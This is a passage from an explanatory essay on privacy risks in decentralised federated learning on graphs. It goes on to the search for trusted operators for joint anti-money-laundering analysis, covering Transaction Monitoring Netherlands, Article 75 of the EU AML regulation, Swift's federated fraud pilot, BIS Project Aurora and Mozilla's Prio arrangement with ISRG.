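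They tested their attacks on images and one text task, not on graphs. But subtracting and cancelling weights works for any model, and GRAIN shows that graph gradients can reveal whole molecules.

### Few peers or many

A participant with few peers is more exposed because less of other people's data is mixed into its model. In a chain of five, the participant at one end gives its only peer's latest weights a share of 1/2 in its model, while weights from the far end reach it with a share of only 1/54. The models that participants send early in training therefore reflect mainly their own data and that of their closest peers. Pasquini and colleagues measured this exposure with membership inference, which guesses whether a particular record was in someone's training data. In networks of 36 participants, the attack became less accurate as each participant's number of peers increased from 3 to 24.

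When a participant has few peers, it is also easier for one attacker to receive models from all of them, and each peer has more influence. In an "echo attack", the attacker sends a target's own update back to it, which makes the target's model memorise the target's data. The attack worked best on targets with few peers.

Adding peers exposes each participant's model directly to more parties. If participants mask their updates so that only the sum is visible, a fully connected network can give the same privacy against honest-but-curious participants as a server. But 30 participants would need 435 links instead of 30, and each participant would have to communicate as much as a server does. An attacker with two accounts could also isolate one participant's update by comparing the sums the two accounts receive.

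Other defences have similar drawbacks. Limiting how much a peer can change a participant's model makes takeovers harder, but leaves more information about that participant's data in it. Participants who add noise locally don't have to trust their peers, but *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) notes that this often makes the models much less useful.

### Replies from researchers who favour peer networks

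Pasquini and colleagues conclude that removing the server brings no security advantage. In *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*, Ji, Heusdens and colleagues (2024) object that this conclusion assumes an honest server, and that the lack of one is a main reason for participants to exchange models directly. They also consider the membership test unreliable, and two such tests gave inconsistent results in their experiments.

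Ji and colleagues compare one dishonest server with one dishonest peer. If ten participants have four peers each, a server that receives unmasked gradients can read all ten participants' gradients, but a dishonest peer can read only four of the other nine. They prove that average leakage is therefore lower without a server, unless every participant is connected to every other. With secure aggregation, however, leakage is lowest with a trustworthy server.

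The exposure is less even than this average suggests, because the dishonest peer reads those four gradients in full. There are also ten participants who might be dishonest, instead of one server. The proof counts only the gradients a peer receives directly, although the peer also receives mixtures of other participants' gradients in later exchanges. With secure aggregation, the theory and simulations show leakage falling as participants gain peers, but the paper states the opposite when discussing its image attacks.

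Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), a team that includes two of the same researchers, defend a different method in *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization*. Each participant first sends every peer a secret random number for each weight. The training calculation uses these numbers, and afterwards the participants send only the changes in the numbers. Colluding peers can learn how an honest participant's gradient changes between steps, and the sum of the gradients in each connected group of honest participants. With enough randomness, they learn almost nothing else about a single gradient.

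Yu and colleagues prove that this approach never leaks more than training through a server that sees every gradient. For neural networks, attackers reconstructed images less well than they did from the data a server receives. For logistic regression, a simple model without hidden layers, the approach had no privacy advantage. If a participant has only one record, an attacker can still recover it exactly by dividing the change in the weight gradient by the change in the bias gradient.

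Participants with few peers remain exposed here too. If A's only peer is dishonest, A is the only member of its honest group, so the group's "sum" is A's own gradient. The secret numbers also help only if the network has at least as many links as participants, so they would not help the line of three. Yu and colleagues consider eavesdroppers and honest-but-curious participants, but not malicious ones who send false weights.

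The two sides mostly disagree about which server to compare a peer network with. A small peer network can be safer than a server that reads every update, but it is harder to justify as a replacement for an honest server that receives only masked sums.

### Several servers

Organisations could also split the coordination among several servers. In *A Graph Federated Architecture with Privacy Preserving Learning* (Rizk and Sayed, 2021), each server combines masked updates from its own participants, then averages the result with neighbouring servers. The "graph" in the title is this network of servers, not the training data.

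The servers add noise that cancels across the network. If A, B and C in the line were servers, A could send B its weight plus 0.3 and subtract 0.15 from the copy it keeps. B gives A's message a share of one third, which raises B's result by 0.1. A gives its own copy a share of two thirds, which lowers A's result by 0.1, so the average over all servers is unchanged. In a simulation of ten servers with 50 participants each, training worked nearly as well as without noise.

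The privacy guarantee weakens quickly, however. With fixed noise, $\varepsilon$ after $i$ rounds is proportional to $i(i+1)$, so it is about 92 times as large after 100 rounds as after 10. Participants still depend on their own server to send the right model and stay online.

### Members, peers and software

Even without an aggregation server, someone has to decide who may join. If anyone can join and choose their peers, an attacker can connect to a target and to all of its peers. Pasquini and colleagues note that fixed rules about peers are hard to enforce without a central organiser. A malicious organiser could connect itself to every participant and become as powerful as a malicious server. Participants could instead connect only to organisations they trust, but they would then depend on those peers being trustworthy.

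DUPLEX has such an organiser, a coordinator. Wang and colleagues point out that any device can take this role and that the coordinator doesn't receive the models. But it chooses every device's peers in each round, so a malicious coordinator could assign itself the peers it needs for the attacks above.

Participants must also agree on the model's design, the starting weights and how often to exchange models. *SpreadGNN*'s proof requires everyone to start from the same weights. Whoever supplies the software could change these settings, or add code that sends out raw records, unless the participants check each new version.

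A blockchain could help participants agree on some of this. It is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so that no single one can secretly alter past entries. The group could use it to record the members, the peer network and a hash of the approved software, which would stop a coordinator from telling different participants different things. But a blockchain doesn't settle who deserves to be a member. In a private one, the founding organisations still choose who may maintain the ledger. An open one may make fake accounts expensive, but paying for an account doesn't show that a participant is honest.

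It also can't stop a peer from analysing the models it receives. If participants stored unencrypted updates on the ledger, everyone with a copy could run gradient inversion on them, including people who joined years later. The group could store only hashes and send the models privately, but the peers who received the models could still run the same attacks.

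## Banks and other bodies in search of a trusted operator

Peer networks still need someone to admit members and supply the software, and most of the other designs need an outside organisation to run a server, host an enclave or distribute random numbers. The papers mostly assume a suitable organisation exists. Banks that want to trace money across institutions have had to find one. Five Dutch banks founded a company for this purpose and decided four years later to wind it down.

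### Transaction Monitoring Netherlands

The idea of monitoring payments jointly came out of round tables that the Dutch central bank held in 2017 and 2018, according to Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020). ABN AMRO's *Dutch banks join forces to fight money-laundering* (2019) then announced a six-month study with ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank. The banks wanted to know whether a joint organisation could do this and what legal problems it would face.

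Five Dutch banks formally set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) on 10 July 2020. *Dutch Banks Forge Ahead with Joint Transaction Monitoring* (2020) reported that TMNL would look for unusual payments between the banks, starting with those of corporate clients. Comsure's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light* (2020) put the five banks' traffic at 9.8 billion payments a year, or 27 million a day. The smallest dataset used to test CE-FedGNN, the algorithm for graphs divided among banks, contains less than five hours' worth of payments at that rate.

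TMNL was the kind of trusted central operator that federated learning is designed to avoid. The five banks owned it jointly and let it analyse their combined payments, so none had to send its payments to a company owned by a single rival. In November 2023, TMNL opened to more banks and said this would make its work more effective (AML Intelligence, 2023).

The company started work before it had the legal basis it needed. Loyens & Loeff's *The EU AML package and implications for the Dutch draft action plan* explains that Dutch law did not allow banks to monitor transactions jointly. A government bill would have let them outsource this work to a joint facility, but the lower house of parliament declared the bill "controversial", which postponed a decision until a new government took office.

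In a debate in the Dutch House of Representatives, one member cited the data protection authority's warning of "unprecedented mass surveillance" under the bill. The member also noted that the Council of State, which advises on bills, had recommended dropping joint monitoring.

Better cryptography would not have answered these critics. Secret sharing or an enclave could have kept TMNL's staff from reading the payments, but a program would still have checked the payments of huge numbers of innocent customers, any of whom could have lost a bank account because of a false alarm.

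### The regulation that ended TMNL

While the Dutch bill waited, the EU was negotiating a new anti-money-laundering regulation. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Bestrijden witwassen en terrorismefinanciering* (2024), a letter to parliament, describes how the rules on joint monitoring came about. The European Commission's original proposal did not mention data sharing between banks. The Netherlands, Denmark and Germany suggested letting each member state decide whether to permit joint facilities. The European Parliament insisted on the same rule in every member state, and by the end only the Netherlands still expressly wanted the national option.

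The resulting regulation covers more businesses than the Dutch bill but lets them share less data, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Aangepaste stukken TK samenloop AML-pakket en wetsvoorstel PvA witwassen* (2024). It applies to all businesses with anti-money-laundering duties, including banks and notaries, and they need no further national law to set up a joint facility. They may not share all transactions, only data on customers who have a higher risk of money laundering or whose risk they cannot judge without more information.

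TMNL covered customers at every level of risk. Mondaq's *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire* reports that a Dutch newspaper revealed in February 2024 that TMNL could not continue in its existing form. In April, finance ministry officials drafted a letter proposing to remove joint monitoring from the Dutch bill. In July, the banks decided to wind TMNL down because its model was incompatible with the regulation. *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (O'Donoghue, 2024) reports that they planned to explore a model that would comply.

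The regulation does not apply until July 2027, so it did not force the banks to stop three years earlier. They probably stopped then because, without the clause in the Dutch bill, TMNL had no prospect of a firm legal basis in the meantime, and they would have had to rebuild its system for 2027 anyway.

Law professor Birgit Snijder-Kuipers stresses in Privacy-Web's *Dit betekent nieuwe Europese wet voor vooruitstrevende witwasaanpak Nederlandse banken* that the regulation sets requirements for how carefully banks exchange data, and that some forms of cooperation remain possible.

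### What banks may share from July 2027

Article 75 of the European Union's regulation calls a joint arrangement a "partnership for information sharing". The article was probably meant for customer files and warnings about suspicious payments, but several of its rules would also affect banks that train a GNN together.

| Rule | Likely effect on a shared GNN |
|---|---|
| Members may share data only on higher-risk customers, certain other listed groups, and customers whose risk they need more information to judge | The shared graph has gaps wherever a payment leads to an ordinary customer |
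| Supervisors check the partnership before it starts and can demand an independent audit | The operator has to open its system to inspection |
| Members may share the output of machine learning only if people adequately oversee the process | Banks cannot leave an automatic exchange of vectors unsupervised |
| Members record every exchange and keep what they receive, normally until five years after the customer leaves | Banks may have to store the vectors they receive from each other |
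| Members may pass the information on only in a few cases, such as a request from the police or a court | Data could still reach the authorities |

The first rule matters most for a graph. In the earlier chain of four accounts, suppose only a2 counts as higher-risk. Bank B may not share data on b1, so bank A again computes a neighbour mean of 1 for a2 instead of 3. Money launderers would have a reason to send money through accounts that look ordinary. Bank B might argue that it needs more information on b1 because a2 has paid b1, but if that argument always worked, the rule would restrict little.

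The storage rule could weaken some technical protections. Many attacks on vectors and gradients work as well years later, so an archive of vectors would give an attacker more to analyse. It is unclear whether the rule covers vectors. If it does, designs in which banks receive only averages or secret shares would leave less readable data in the archive.

Official guidance may come too late for banks that want to start on 10 July 2027, the day the rules begin to apply. In July 2026, the EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities, announced that it would write joint guidelines with AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority. They plan to consult the public on a draft in the first half of 2027.

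Legal uncertainty is one obstacle. Another is that Dutch banks and other businesses make little use of the sharing powers they already have, according to official notes published with the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgang nieuwe anti-witwasaanpak* (2025). The Dutch and German financial intelligence units, which receive reports of suspicious payments, are running a pilot with several banks to see what could work under Article 75. In the pilot, they exchange information on specific cases, as current law allows, and do not monitor payments in bulk.

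### Whether model updates are personal data

Federated learning might avoid some of these limits if a model update did not count as information about a customer. The EDPB states that sharing information under Article 75 means processing personal data, but its announcement does not cover model updates.

In its Opinion 28/2024, the board said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of obtaining that data from it, by direct extraction or through queries, is insignificant. Authorities have to judge this case by case, so developers cannot assume that a model is anonymous merely because it consists of weights.

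If authorities applied the same test to the messages that banks send during training, a gradient from a single small graph would often fail, since GRAIN can rebuild whole molecules from such gradients. A sum of updates from thirty banks, each trained on many accounts, would be much more likely to pass. CE-FedGNN's vectors would be the least likely to pass, because each describes one account and the receiving bank has to know which one.

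Federated learning on graphs is harder to do lawfully than ordinary federated learning. Even if the updates were anonymous, each bank would need a legal basis for training on its own records, because this involves processing personal data.

### Swift's server

Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks worldwide, has tried to detect fraud without pooling data. Dave and Santhanagopalan (2024) of Google Cloud announced that Swift would open a test environment with synthetic data in the first half of 2025.

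Finextra's *Google Cloud joins with Swift in fight against fraud* reports that each bank trains a model on its own data and sends what the model has learned to a central server that Swift manages. According to PYMNTS's *Google Cloud and Swift Partner on AI Model Training*, the design includes secure aggregation, and each bank's data stay encrypted throughout. Rhino Health supplies the federated learning software, and the consultancy Capgemini manages the installation. Google also mentions confidential computing, which means processing data in secure hardware.

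The banks therefore have to trust Swift, Rhino Health's software and, if the system uses secure hardware, the chip maker and whoever hosts the machines.

The participants included ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo. FinTech Global's *Swift AI tests double fraud detection success* (2025) reports that the tests, which used synthetic data, doubled the success of fraud detection. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because it could mean finding 80% of fraud instead of 40%, or 10% instead of 5%. Real criminals may also change their methods once banks start to detect them. Swift says it aims to demonstrate the effect on real-world fraud, but it does not appear to have published such results by December 2026.

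Swift has an unusual advantage as an operator because it already carries many of the messages that create links between banks. If Swift ran the server, delivering b1's vector to bank A would often reveal a connection that Swift could already find in its own traffic. But a dishonest Swift could combine the updates with those messages.

The components that PYMNTS lists include no exchange of account vectors. Swift's experiments therefore tested whether banks would let a shared body combine their models, which is easier to ask of them than letting it pass on data about individual customers.

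### How much joint analysis adds

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, has measured what banks could gain by analysing payments together. Its Project Aurora planted laundering patterns in synthetic payments from more than 155,000 accounts at 29 institutions in six countries. The researchers compared what could be detected by a single institution, across a whole country and across several countries. They also tested centralised, decentralised and mixed forms of cooperation, according to Finextra's *BIS explores use of data, tech and collaboration to combat money laundering*.

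BIS's *Project Aurora Phase 2* reports that the first phase detected three times as much money laundering and reduced false alarms by up to 80%. The size of these gains depends partly on how the researchers planted the laundering in the data. If they spread most of it across several banks, a bank working alone had little chance of finding it. Tests of CE-FedGNN on simulated payments showed a smaller benefit, though on a different measure.

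Aurora makes a good case for cooperation but leaves open who should organise it. In a later project, the BIS looked for criminal patterns within real-time retail payment systems, using as little data as possible. The operator of such a system already processes payments between many banks, so the banks would not have to send their records to a new organisation. But the operator usually knows less about the customers than their banks do, and it cannot follow money through other payment systems.

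### A contest with attackers

The British and American governments held prize challenges for privacy-preserving federated learning. In the first phase, the judges chose 12 winning papers from 76 entries and awarded $157,000, according to NSF's *Winners Announced in First Phase of U.S.-UK Privacy-Enhancing Technologies Prize Challenges*. Wired-Gov reported that one track was for systems that flag unusual payments, using synthetic data from Swift. The other was for forecasting each person's risk of infection in a pandemic, using a synthetic population and its network of contacts.

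In both tracks, some links join people whose records are in different places. In the second phase, "blue teams" built working systems and "red teams" then tried to break them, according to UKRI's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Prize Challenges winners*. DrivenData's *U.K. PETs Prize Challenge* lists the company Trūata as the best red team in the British contest, which had a separate prize for dealing well with regulation.

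Outside attackers are valuable because many of the defences described earlier have faced only attacks that their own developers chose. But a contest cannot test whether an operator would keep its promises for years, or whether rival banks would agree to use that operator.

### A second operator for Firefox

FedPerGNN needs two servers whose operators do not share what they receive, but the paper does not say who the second operator might be. Mozilla had to find a second operator for Firefox because it wanted statistics, such as how often people visit different web pages, without learning what any one person had done.

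Mozilla uses Prio, a scheme by Dan Boneh and Henry Corrigan-Gibbs that splits each measurement into secret shares for two servers, called aggregators. Each aggregator adds up the shares it receives, and the total can be recovered only by combining the two sums. DDP-SA does the same with model updates, using several servers.

Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) explains that the company needed an independent and trustworthy partner. Mozilla runs one aggregator itself and chose Divvi Up, a service of the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), to run the other, citing ISRG's excellent reputation. ISRG also runs Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that many websites use for encrypted connections.

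ISRG was offering this service before Mozilla signed up. It announced the project in November 2020 and by June 2021 was processing data for Apple and Google's Covid-19 exposure notification system, according to Divvi Up. In *Introducing Prio Services*, ISRG told customers they would have to find the other operator themselves. Mozilla took that role itself. ISRG (2023) names Mozilla as one of Divvi Up's first two subscribers, along with Horizontal, a nonprofit whose app helps people document human rights violations.

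The obvious weakness of the arrangement is that Mozilla is a customer of the organisation that is supposed to keep it from reading the data. Mozilla's *Firefox service providers and partners* lists Divvi Up as a service provider. ISRG's *Divvi Up Funding Update* records support from the Internet Society Foundation, which may make ISRG less dependent on any one customer. ISRG also has a strong reason to be honest, because a scandal could damage trust in Let's Encrypt.

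A second operator also adds cost and complexity. Divvi Up calls the need for an independently operated server a practical challenge when it discusses an extra layer of protection that would hide who takes part.

Banks could find a second operator for their model updates in the same way. But Prio would not solve FedPerGNN's problem, because finding two people who have rated the same film requires more than computing a sum.

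### What makes an operator acceptable

Joint ownership reduces rivalry among the owners, but not between them and everyone else. A small bank that joined TMNL in 2023 would have entrusted its payment data to a company founded by five competitors. Swift is harder for a few banks to control because it has a much broader membership, though large members may still have more influence than small ones.

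Legal liability gives banks a reason to prefer operators they can supervise closely. Under Article 75, each member of a partnership remains responsible for obeying the law, even if an outside company runs the system. Dutch banks have paid large settlements for failing to prevent money laundering. A bank that missed a laundering ring because of a fault in a shared model could not simply blame the operator, so it would want to inspect the model and its inputs. Cryptography that hides those inputs protects other banks' customers but makes inspection harder.

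The server's location also matters. ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo have their headquarters in Australia, the United States and Italy, and the authorities in whichever country hosts the server may be able to demand what it stores. Secure aggregation and secret sharing help because an operator then has no readable updates to hand over. But if all the shares are in one country, its courts might be able to order both operators to produce them.

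A public body could avoid commercial rivalry. Under the European Union's *Partnerships for information sharing in the field of AML/CFT* (2024), AMLA may set up cross-border partnerships itself. But AMLA will directly supervise up to forty financial institutions after its first selection round, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance. Banks may hesitate to let their supervisor run a system that could expose their failings. The proposal to have a government run VFGNN's server raises the same conflict. AMLA could reduce the conflict by organising the partnership and having another body run the server.

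Funding affects how long an operator lasts and whom it needs to please. TMNL depended on five banks, and when they withdrew, the service ended. Divvi Up has both grants and subscribers, but grants can run out too. An operator that stores nothing readable does less damage if it fails or changes owners, which is another reason to send it only shares or masked updates.

Audits can partly replace trust in an operator's character. EU supervisors can require an independent audit of a partnership, and ISRG publishes the source code of its Prio software. Attestation can show that a machine runs the published program, as long as nobody has stolen the attestation keys. None of these checks would reliably reveal a private agreement between two operators to share what they receive.

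Whoever controls admission to a partnership also has power over the banks left outside. If the shared model works well, criminals may move to banks that cannot use it. An operator could exclude a bank for good reasons, such as poor security or false data, but that bank's rivals would still benefit. A partnership therefore needs published admission rules and a way to appeal.

If several banks act on the same false alarm, a customer could be left without an account anywhere. According to the Dutch Ministry of Finance, Dutch ministers already consider it unacceptable that some honest businesses and nonprofits struggle to get an account. The EU regulation requires each bank to assess shared information itself before refusing a customer. When a bank uses an automated system, a person must take a meaningful part in the decision, and the customer may ask for an explanation and challenge the decision.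 A bank would find it hard to give that explanation if its model relied on vectors from other banks that its staff could not interpret.
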